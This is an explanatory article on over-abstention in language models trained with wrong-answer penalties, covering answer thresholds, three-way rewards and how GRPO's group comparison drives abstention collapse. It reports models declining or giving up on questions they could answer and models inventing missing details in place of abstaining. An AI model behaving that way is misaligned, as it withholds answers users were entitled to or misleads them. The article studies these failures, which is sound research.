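# Over-abstention and premature giving up in language models penalized for wrong answers

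## What is over-abstention, and what kind of training produces it?

Over-abstention is a learned tendency in language models to decline questions they could have answered. It is often a side effect of training meant to reduce hallucination, in which models confidently state false things. One such method trains the model with a score that deducts points for a wrong answer but not for "I don't know". This favors abstaining when the model is likely to be wrong, but training can also lead the model to abstain on questions it would probably get right.

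Penalizing wrong answers can make a model stop attempting questions it can answer. In a small experiment reported in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on short factual questions. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −4.5. The researchers also tracked 500 questions that were not used in training and that the model answered well. The model's median probability of attempting one of these questions fell from 1.000 before training to at most 0.008 after ten training steps, in each of three runs. Yet when the researchers made the model answer anyway, 94% to 97% of its answers were correct.

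### Counting answers, errors and abstentions

An abstention is any response that declines to give an answer because the model does not know or is unsure. A model over-abstains when it abstains on questions it would answer correctly often enough for an attempt to be worthwhile. (How often is enough depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which fixes a break-even probability called the answer threshold.)

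When a model can abstain, its coverage is the share of questions it attempts, and its conditional accuracy is the share of attempted questions it answers correctly. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on factual questions with a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows both ratios for this case.

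| Per 100 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| Wrong | 55.3 | 11.5 |
| Abstained | 6.0 | 53.6 |
| Coverage | 94.0% | 46.4% |
| Conditional accuracy | 41.2% | 75.2% |

Errors fell by almost four fifths and conditional accuracy nearly doubled, but the number of correct answers fell by 3.8 per 100 questions. Neither the error rate nor conditional accuracy shows that loss on its own.

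*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. Suppose one model attempts 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model answers only 0.05% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers fewer than 5% correctly, compared with 72%. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a model that withheld answers at random would make fewer errors, although it would have no skill at deciding when to abstain.

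The training did teach the Llama model something about which questions to skip. The trained model kept 34.9 correct answers per 100 questions, while the untrained model would have kept about 19 if it had cut its coverage to 46.4% by abstaining at random.

It is harder to tell from the table whether the model also over-abstained, because the fall of 3.8 is a net figure. Zhang and colleagues follow each question from before training to after it. Some go from wrong to correct while others go from correct to abstained, so the model can lose more correct answers than the net figure shows. Abstaining on a question it previously got right is also not always a mistake, since that depends on how reliably the model could have answered. If it gets a question right one time in five and happened to do so on the first test, abstaining on the second is sensible when a wrong answer loses as many points as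 a correct one gains.

### Telling over-abstention from refusal and inability

The word "abstention" is also used more broadly in the literature. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) apply it to every refusal to answer and sort the reasons into the query, the model's knowledge and human values. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of requests that isolate each reason. For the query, they pair "When did the film Casino Royale come out?", which is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, with a version that adds the year 2006. For the model's knowledge, they pair a question about who wrote an invented novel, which is beyond what any model knows, with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. For human values, they pair a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with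 one for a tutorial on planning a week's meals.

A model that declines a lock-picking request may know how to pick a lock but refuse because of the potential harm. Refusing too often for this reason is a separate fault from over-abstention and has different causes. A penalty for wrong answers affects how the model decides whether it knows enough to answer.

Itai and colleagues also define an over-abstention rate, the fraction of answerable queries on which the model abstains. They count a query as answerable if it is clear, harmless and about something real, whether or not the model knows the answer. This is a looser standard than the one above, since a small model may not know who wrote a real but obscure novel, and then it is right to abstain.

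Abstention is also different from inability, because a model may abstain on a problem it can solve or give a wrong answer to one it can't. The model's own explanation doesn't settle whether it was unable to solve the problem. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models trained with a penalty began to write phrases such as "I need to give up" and "This is too complex for me", which never appeared without the penalty. In one example, the penalty cut wrong answers from 48.4% to 7.8% and raised abstentions from 0% to 70.3%. By subtraction, correct answers fell from about 52% to 22%, so the model was giving up on a problem it had solved about half the time without the penalty. The penalty helped in another example, where wrong answers fell from 93.8% to 9.4% and correct answers rose to 42.2%.

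A forced-answer test directly checks whether a model could have answered the questions it abstained on. Researchers take those questions, block the abstention, and grade the answers. The first output of Che and colleagues' model was a choice between answering and refusing, so they forced an answer by fixing that choice to "answer". They sampled 256 answers to each question and counted it as within the model's ability only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate was above the answer threshold, about 82% under their penalty. Between 432 and 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, passed every check from the start to the end of training. The repeated checks matter because training can also damage knowledge, and a test only at the end would not show that the model could once answer a question it now gets wrong.

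Other forced-answer tests have found the opposite. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a trained solver failed on 86% of the tasks it had abstained on, against 58% of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the figures were 99% and 85%. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar gap for Qwen3-8B, which had to answer from retrieved documents. Of its forced answers, 10.94% were correct, against 53.84% of those it gave freely.

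Those abstentions look mostly justified, but the average could hide over-abstention on some tasks. If 14% of forced answers succeed, the model may have a one-in-seven chance on every task, in which case abstaining is reasonable throughout. Or it may be able to solve one-seventh of the tasks every time, in which case it is over-abstaining on those. Distinguishing these cases requires many samples per task, like those Che and colleagues took.

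### How verifiable-reward training works

More than one kind of training can produce over-abstention. Wen and colleagues report it from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give a model example questions with "I don't know" as the answer to imitate. The recent experiments mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or an answer key scores each response. Instead of imitating examples, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

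A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on mathematics. One round goes as follows.

1. The model writes several responses to the same question. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question, and smaller groups are common. Because sampling involves chance, the responses differ, and some may be abstentions.
2. The program or answer key gives each response a reward.
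3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that response scored than the rest of its group.
4. The optimizer adjusts the model's weights. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, with a cap on how hard any one step can push.

For response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

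The same "I don't know" can therefore have a positive advantage in a group of wrong answers and a negative one in a group of correct answers. If every response in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the division gives extra weight to questions on which the responses vary little in correctness.

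The training objective usually contains one more term, the KL anchor. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The objective subtracts a multiple of the divergence between the model in training and a reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeekMath* set the multiple to 0.04. The penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting behavior, so a change improves the objective only if it adds more reward than penalty. The anchor does not necessarily prevent abstention collapse, in which a model comes to abstain on nearly everything. Che and colleagues saw this collapse even though they had a KL anchor in place throughout.

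### Two-way and three-way rewards

The procedure works the same way whatever the rewards stand for, so its results depend heavily on how the designer sets them. A two-way reward has one value for a correct answer and another for everything else, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, because a guess always has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews give no credit for "I don't know".

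When Gao and colleagues trained the same Llama model with a two-way reward, its abstentions dropped from 6.0 per 100 questions to none. It gave 56.3 correct answers, compared with 34.9 in the table above, but also 43.7 wrong ones, nearly four times as many as in the table.

A three-way, or ternary, reward has separate values for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Usually, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer incurs a penalty of λ. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets λ to 1, as Gao and colleagues did for the run in the table. Che and colleagues set it to 4.5.

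The difference appears in the advantages. Suppose λ is 1 and a group of four responses to one question contains one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers.

| Response | Two-way reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong (each of two) | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The two-way reward makes the abstention less likely, along with the errors. The three-way reward makes it more likely, which is reasonable because only one attempt in three succeeded. Wei and colleagues give a simpler case, a group with one abstention and one wrong answer. The two-way reward scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from the pair, while the three-way reward moves it toward abstaining.

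### Why this is a fault of the reward

The designer wants a model that abstains only when it can't answer correctly. The three-way reward is an imperfect proxy for this goal because it doesn't check whether the model could have answered. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) places the reward for abstention in a wider class of rewards that credit one verdict without verifying it. Its leading example is a model that must say whether a program has a bug. A test can confirm a bug but cannot confirm that a program is correct, so a reward that credits "correct" whenever its tests find nothing also credits that answer on every buggy program the tests miss. "I don't know" is also rewarded without verification. It earns the same fixed amount on every question, easy or hard, while an attempt earns a reward only if it succeeds. If the penalty for wrong answers is stricter than the designer's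 real priorities, a model that abstains too much is doing what the reward encourages.

The experiment by Che and colleagues is stranger, because its scoring did not favor abstaining. A model that is right 95% of the time averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 4.5, or about 0.73 points per question, if it answers, and zero if it abstains. The model still abstained on nearly all of the 500 questions, which lowered its score, so the explanation must lie in how training changed the model.

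The researchers deliberately built a training set on which answering everything would lose points, so the result is evidence that this can happen but little evidence of how common it is. Four fifths of the training questions were hard. The model got these right only 15% to 35% of the time, and abstaining was the correct policy on them. In a control run, the researchers switched off the reward signal from the hard questions and left the easy questions and the KL anchor unchanged. The model's median probability of attempting the 500 questions then stayed at 1.000 at every check. The reward signal from the hard questions had therefore made the model more likely to abstain, even on questions it could answer.

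## When should a model answer if wrong answers are penalized?

A model should answer when its chance of being right is high enough to justify the points it risks. Call that chance *q*. Under the usual three-way reward, an attempt earns 1 point with probability *q* and loses λ points with probability 1 − *q*, so its average score is

*q* − λ(1 − *q*)

An abstention scores 0. Answering is therefore the better choice when *q* − λ(1 − *q*) is above 0, which rearranges to

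*q* > λ / (1 + λ)

The fraction on the right is the answer threshold. The penalty is the number of correct answers needed to offset one wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, a model breaks even when it gets three questions right for each one it gets wrong, or 75% accuracy.

| Wrong-answer penalty (λ) | Answer threshold | Average score for answering with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 |
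| 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 |
| 20 | 95.2% | −3.20 |

Raising the penalty from 9 to 20 raises the threshold by only about five percentage points, but it more than doubles the points lost on a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that answering when the model should abstain, or abstaining when it should answer, loses (1 + λ) times the gap between *q* and the threshold. Abstaining on a question the model would certainly get right loses 1 point whatever the penalty, while attempting a hopeless one loses λ points. If a model can't tell these two kinds of question apart, a penalty of 20 makes it better to abstain on all of them unless the questions it would get right outnumber the hopeless ones by more than 20 to 1.

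The same arithmetic applies to a whole test, where the average score per question is coverage × (1 + λ) × (conditional accuracy − answer threshold). A model therefore scores better than it would by always abstaining only if its conditional accuracy is above the threshold. With a penalty of 1, Gao and colleagues' Llama model scored −16.6 points per 100 questions before training and +23.4 after it. At that penalty, the model gained far more points from making fewer errors than it lost from giving fewer correct answers.

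The rule takes *q* as given, but on a reasoning problem *q* depends on how long the model works. *Honesty over Accuracy* points out that a model often decides whether to answer before it has an answer to judge, when it could still search further or check its work. Suppose the penalty is 3 and a half-finished attempt has a 30% chance of being right, but a few more steps would raise that to 90%. If those steps take little compute, stopping is premature, even if the model correctly judges that its current chance is 30%, well below the threshold.

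### Chow's rule and confidence targets

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Chow considered a classifier that either assigns an input to a class or rejects it, with a penalty for rejecting that the designer sets. The best policy is to reject whenever the expected penalty for the best guess exceeds the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct classification, the classifier should reject when its most likely class has a probability of at most 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for rejecting (*Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, 2023).

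Chow's threshold, 1 − *c*, matches the one above once the scores are rescaled. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + λ points less. Dividing both losses by 1 + λ gives a wrong answer a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of *c* = 1/(1 + λ), so 1 − *c* = λ/(1 + λ).

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* starts from the threshold and works back to the penalty. It proposes that test instructions state a confidence target *t* and tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Putting λ = *t*/(1 − *t*) into λ/(1 + λ) gives *t* again. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

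The proposal is to put these targets in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm varies with the application and the user. If the instructions state the target, one model could score best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. If they don't, a model that often abstains will score higher under some penalties, and a model that rarely abstains will score higher under others.

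Other papers rescale the points. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns 0, so the threshold for answering is τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. Dividing both by 0.15 gives the usual 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of about 5.7 for a wrong one.

The answer threshold differs from the conditional accuracy a designer wants, though the two are easily confused. The threshold applies to the least certain question the model should attempt, while conditional accuracy averages over all the questions it attempts, most of which are safer. Suppose a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the designer wants 90% of its answers to be correct. A threshold of 80% achieves that with 20% coverage. A threshold of 90% raises conditional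 accuracy to 95% but halves coverage to 10%. Franc and colleagues prove more generally that the policy that answers as many questions as possible while keeping its average error rate under a cap also uses a threshold, and that it can accept individual questions with a risk of error above the cap.

### Why designers want a penalty

A two-way reward scores abstentions the same as wrong answers, so the answer threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. All but one of the benchmarks that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch passes its tests. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades responses against a rubric, but even there an admission of uncertainty may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.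 A developer who tunes a model to score well on these benchmarks has little reason to teach it to abstain.

There is some direct evidence that training has the effect expected from these incentives. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others left out necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. The main measure was how often a model abstained when it should. Larger models did barely better than small ones. Reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, often because they invented the missing information.

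The 24% figure is based on two pairs of models, DeepSeek R1 Distill against Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 against Qwen2.5 32B. The more direct evidence about verifiable-reward training comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. It fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

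These results show that models miss cues that a question has no answer. They are weaker evidence about questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, where the wrong-answer penalty mainly applies. But a binary reward favors guessing in both cases.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Designers would have less need to train models with a penalty for wrong answers if stating the penalty in the prompt were enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested this on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The prompts allowed "I don't know" as a response, listed the points for each outcome and told the model to maximize its expected reward. The penalty was 1, 5, 25 or 100, and a control prompt mentioned no penalty.

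The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained under any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. A penalty of 100 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 99%. Under that penalty, even a model that gets 6% of questions wrong would average about −5 points per question, while always abstaining would score zero. In one math example with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response and then gave a wrong number.

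On the harder GPQA questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.91% with no stated penalty to 20.76% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.56% to 10.94%.

In a 2026 study, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on models that included Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, and penalties from 0.1 to 100 again barely changed how often the models abstained. The researchers also asked for a confidence estimate with each answer, then applied the threshold rule to that estimate instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this raised the average scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above, but the scores stayed below zero. A model with accurate confidence estimates would not lose points on average by following the rule, so these estimates were too high.

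*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites other tests, from a 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues, in which four frontier models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. That looks like the opposite error, abstaining too often, since abstaining at that threshold is right only when the chance of being correct is below 10%.

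Moon's experiment shows that a prompt can produce over-abstention without any training. It tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a scoring rule equivalent to the one above. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of short factual questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold.

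Much of that abstention was unwarranted. At the 50% threshold, the models answered only 7% of the questions. Moon built a filter that estimated each answer's chance of being right from the model's own judgment of it. The filter let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were correct. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the filter's choices score about 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 for the models' own choices. The filter had the advantage of graded answers from the same question set, but its results show that the models could have scored higher by answering many more questions.

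At least one of the strongest models now abstains often. *FinCutBench* (2026) gave five models multiple-choice questions about financial events from January to September 2026, with and without an "I don't know" option. With the option available, GPT-6-Astra answered only a small number of questions. All five models gave fewer correct answers but were right more often when they answered. The drop in correct answers alone doesn't show over-abstention, because a model that must choose among four options gets some questions right by luck.

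### Exams that deduct marks

Exam designers had to deal with guessing long before AI developers did. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists several exams that deduct marks for wrong answers or once did, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Their instructions state the scoring, so test takers can work out when to guess.

Suppose each question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. The answer threshold is then 20%, the same as the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so guessing earns about 0.06 points more on average than leaving the question blank.

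Some students leave such questions blank anyway. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* links this to risk aversion, since a cautious student with partial knowledge may prefer a certain zero to a guess that would gain points on average. Students of equal ability can therefore get different scores.

*Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* pooled answers from 15 exams with large gender differences, where students could mark each statement true or false, or abstain. Women abstained 3% more than men and gave 3% fewer correct answers, with no significant difference in wrong answers. If the extra abstentions had replaced blind guesses, about half of those guesses would have been wrong, so women would have given fewer wrong answers than men. The results suggest instead that women would have gotten most of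 the extra skipped questions right.

This evidence is indirect, because the study compared groups and did not make anyone answer the skipped questions. The researchers also chose exams where the gender gap was large. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* found no significant difference between men and women on tests that deducted marks, so the effect is not universal.

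Risk aversion does not carry over directly to language models, since training usually maximizes average reward and gives no bonus for a predictable score. A model that abstains when answering would raise its expected score must be doing so for some other reason.

### Three causes of over-abstention

The penalty may be larger than the harm an error does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should attempt any question it has more than a 50% chance of getting right. Training with a penalty of 9 teaches it to abstain whenever that chance is below 90%. The model is then following its reward correctly, but withholding answers that its users would have wanted. Designers make this mistake unknowingly when they set the confidence threshold equal to the accuracy they want on attempted questions.

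Gao and colleagues' two trained models show how the real cost of an error can reverse a comparison. If an error costs 1 point, the model trained with a penalty of 1 beats the one trained with a two-way reward by 23.4 points to 12.6 per 100 questions. If it costs half a point, the two-way model wins by about 34 to 29. The two are level when an error costs about two thirds of a point. (A model trained with a penalty of one half might beat both.)

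A model may also underestimate its chance of being right, and so abstain when its true chance is above the threshold. When the threshold is high, even a small underestimate can cause this. With a penalty of 20, a model that is right 97% of the time will abstain if it underestimates itself by two percentage points. Underestimation could also explain the steady abstention in Moon's experiment, because a model that puts its chance of being right below 50% on nearly every question would abstain on those questions at a threshold of 50% and at every higher threshold.

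Finally, training may fail to reach the policy that would earn the highest reward, as happened in Che and colleagues' experiment. This failure can be temporary. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy logic puzzles around step 80 but on only about 10% by step 300, with the same reward throughout.

Depending on the cause, the remedy for over-abstention is a smaller penalty, better estimates of the chance of success, or a change to the training procedure. Forcing the model to answer questions it skipped can help identify the cause. Suppose the appropriate penalty for an error is 1, but training used 9. The model should then answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, but training rewards answering only above 90%. If the model is right 70% of the time on a question it had skipped, the penalty alone explains the abstention. If it is right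 97% of the time, abstaining was a mistake even under the training reward, and the cause is either underestimation or a failure of training. Telling those two apart requires measuring the model's own estimate of its chance of success, which is hard to do reliably. When Moon compared models' decisions with several such measures, the results varied with the model version and the grading method.

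## How does comparing answers within a group favor silence?

Training can miss the best-scoring policy partly because of how GRPO turns rewards into updates. Under the three-way reward, an abstention always scores 0, but its advantage depends on the other responses in its group.

The table shows the advantages in groups of eight responses when the wrong-answer penalty is 1.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of "I don't know" |
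|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | – | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | +1.98 | −0.90 | +0.54 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | +1.44 | −1.12 | +0.16 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | +1.12 | −1.44 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | +0.77 | – | −1.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | – | – | 0 |

In the first row, the rewards add up to −5, with a mean of −0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each abstention gets 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong answer gets −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. The update makes "I don't know" more likely on that question.

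Abstentions still have a positive advantage when a correct answer replaces one of the wrong ones. The correct answer gets the largest advantage, +1.98, but each abstention gets +0.54. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's mean reward as the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention scores 0, so it beats that mean whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

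With a penalty of λ, an abstention scores above the group's mean when λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of correct ones. This happens exactly when the success rate among the group's attempts is below the answer threshold. The comparison therefore applies the right rule, but to the success rate in a handful of attempts instead of the model's true chance of being right.

A small group of attempts can misrepresent how often the model is right. Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so it should answer. Wrong answers will still outnumber correct ones in about 32% of groups of five attempts, and each of those groups pushes the model toward abstaining. Over many groups, the pushes toward answering outweigh those toward abstaining, so noise alone does not explain lasting over-abstention at this penalty.

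The last row is harder to recover from, because eight identical rewards give the model no learning signal. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem under right-or-wrong rewards, in groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Loss and accuracy curves look stable while this happens, so a developer who watches only those curves can miss it.

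A group of eight wrong answers also gives no signal under the three-way reward, so a model cannot learn to abstain on a question until it happens to abstain once. Likewise, a model that keeps abstaining cannot learn to answer until it happens to try. Che and colleagues calculate that if a model abstains 99.9% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no attempt.

### When a correct answer counts against abstaining

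Wei and colleagues sort groups that contain abstentions into two types. They call a group "pro-abstention" if its other responses are all wrong, and "anti-abstention" if at least one is correct. They say the second type penalizes abstaining.

Under the two-way reward, abstentions and wrong answers get the same score, so a single correct answer lifts the group's mean above the score for abstaining. Under the three-way reward with a penalty of 1, the mean is above that score only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. The group with one correct answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions is "anti-abstention" by definition, yet under this reward it makes the model more likely to abstain. The advantages of its three abstentions add up to +1.62 and those of its five attempts to −1.62.

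Wei and colleagues found that, as training went on, abstentions became rarer in "anti-abstention" groups and more common in "pro-abstention" groups. This is compatible with the arithmetic if most of the groups with a correct answer had more correct answers than wrong ones. That is plausible for their Llama-3.1-8B model, which was right about as often as it was wrong on the same benchmark before training.

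They also credit the group comparison with preventing excessive abstention. It can do that on questions the model usually gets right, but not on those the model usually gets wrong and could learn to answer.

### The abstention trap

Early in training, questions of that kind may be common. Gao and colleagues ran a pilot study to see which groups shape abstention at this stage. They sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of short factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They excluded groups with only one kind of response, whose advantages are all zero, and groups without abstentions, which do not directly teach the model when to abstain.

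The remaining groups mixed wrong answers with abstentions, correct answers with abstentions, or all three. Groups of the first kind were the most common. In these groups, an abstention has a positive advantage under any reward that ranks it above a wrong answer, so the early updates mostly push the model toward abstaining.

This fits what the researchers had already seen. When they trained the Llama model on Natural Questions with the three-way reward, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell. Gao and colleagues call this pattern the "abstention trap" because once a model abstains on every question, all its responses get the same reward and it has no differences to learn from.

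Much of the early push toward abstaining is justified. Five failures in five attempts are strong evidence that a question is hard, since a question the model gets right 60% of the time would produce them only 1% of the time. But the update also changes weights that the model uses on other questions, which is how hard questions could lead the model to abstain on easy ones in the experiment by Che and colleagues.

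The push toward abstaining can also come too early, because the model may be able to learn to answer questions it gets wrong at the start. Training with the two-way reward gave the Llama model 17.6 more correct answers per 100 questions. At least 11.6 of those were on questions it had previously answered wrong, since it had rarely abstained before training. A model that learns to abstain on such questions in the first few steps stops making the attempts it would have learned from.

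Three-way training does not always end in total abstention. Gao and colleagues repeated it with batches of 64, 128 and 256 questions. Correct answers dropped early at every size, but they report 100% abstention only for the smallest batch. This may be partly because smaller batches mean more updates from the same number of questions. Wei and colleagues also used batches of 64, with the same model family and rewards, yet their model abstained on only 24% of test questions. Their model could answer from retrieved documents, so there were probably fewer questions on which every attempt failed.

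A model can also get stuck always answering. Gao and colleagues trained one model with a two-way reward until it never abstained, then switched to a reward that favored abstaining on questions it could not answer. The model still never abstained, because its samples contained no abstentions for the new reward to reinforce.

### What dividing by the spread does to the penalty

The size of the penalty gives a designer much less control over this than they might expect, because GRPO's last step divides by the standard deviation.

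Take the group with five wrong answers and three abstentions again, but raise the penalty from 1 to 4. The mean falls from −0.625 to −2.5, and the standard deviation rises from 0.484 to 1.936. Both are four times as large, so the division cancels the change, and the advantages are still +1.29 and −0.77. The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. If *h* responses earn the higher reward and *l* earn the lower one, the advantages are

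√(*l* / *h*) for the higher reward and −√(*h* / *l*) for the lower

The formula does not include the rewards themselves, so in the groups that dominated the pilot study, a penalty of 100 pushes the model toward abstaining no harder than a penalty of 1. Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.9 does not help either if a wrong answer still scores −1, because abstaining still scores higher and the advantages stay the same.

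The penalty does matter in groups with all three kinds of response, though not quite in the way you might expect from its name. The table shows the group with one correct answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions.

| Response | Advantage with λ = 1 | Advantage with λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.98 | +1.34 |
| "I don't know" | +0.54 | +0.87 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.99 |

Quadrupling the penalty makes a wrong answer's advantage only slightly more negative. It has a larger effect on the other responses, lowering the correct answer's advantage and raising that of the abstentions.

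Raising the reward for abstaining has the same side effect. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group together does not change GRPO's advantages, so keeping the penalty at 1 and raising the reward for abstaining to 0.6 produces exactly the right-hand column. Pan and colleagues call this a coupling problem because all responses share one mean and one standard deviation, so changing the reward for abstaining also alters the advantages of correct and wrong answers. *UCPO* (2026) describes a "Ternary Imbalance Problem" that arises when GRPO includes a reward for uncertainty.

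Pan and colleagues tested a reward for abstaining that rose with the share of failed attempts in the group. Average accuracy on AbstentionBench was 66.31% with this reward, compared with 67.07% with a fixed reward of 0. The F1 score for abstention, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of warranted abstentions the model made, rose from 72.45 to 72.60. These differences are small and come from single training runs, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect, but accuracy did fall, as expected from the arithmetic.

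*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that comparison within a group also underestimates the advantage of correct answers when the success rate on a question is below 50%, and that it may penalize wrong answers too heavily when the rate is low enough. Suppose a model that always answers gets a question right 10% of the time. About 43% of groups of eight will then contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from them. In the remaining groups the average success rate is about 18%, so a correct answer exceeds the average by less than it should. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

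### When answers become rare

The penalty loses its remaining influence once a model has nearly stopped answering. Groups then seldom contain more than one attempt. Che and colleagues show that a lone attempt in a group of *G* responses has an advantage of

+√(*G* − 1) if it is correct and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong

In groups of eight, these advantages are +2.65 and −2.65, whatever the penalty. One success therefore counts as much as one failure, as it would with a penalty of 1, so the model learns an answer threshold of 50% regardless of what the designer intended.

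With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, it is below that threshold, and each attempt loses 0.65 points on average. But when attempts are rare, 70% of them receive +2.65 and 30% receive −2.65, so training makes the model more likely to answer. The same happens for any success rate between 50% and 82%, so in this range the division encourages errors that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

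The effect weakens as attempts become more common, and eventually reverses. If the model can adjust to each question separately, it settles at an intermediate attempt rate. Che and colleagues show that for large groups this rate is on the order of 1/*G*, so it depends on the group size rather than the penalty. In small groups the rate can be much higher. For groups of eight, the same calculation gives an attempt rate of about 20% on a question with a 60% success rate, and about 70% on one with a 70% success rate.

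A penalty below 1 reverses the distortion. With a penalty of 0.5, the intended threshold is 33%, so a model should attempt a question that it gets right 40% of the time. If it rarely does, an attempt is usually the only one in its group. Most of these lone attempts fail, and each failure counts as much as a success, so training pushes the model toward silence on a question it should attempt.

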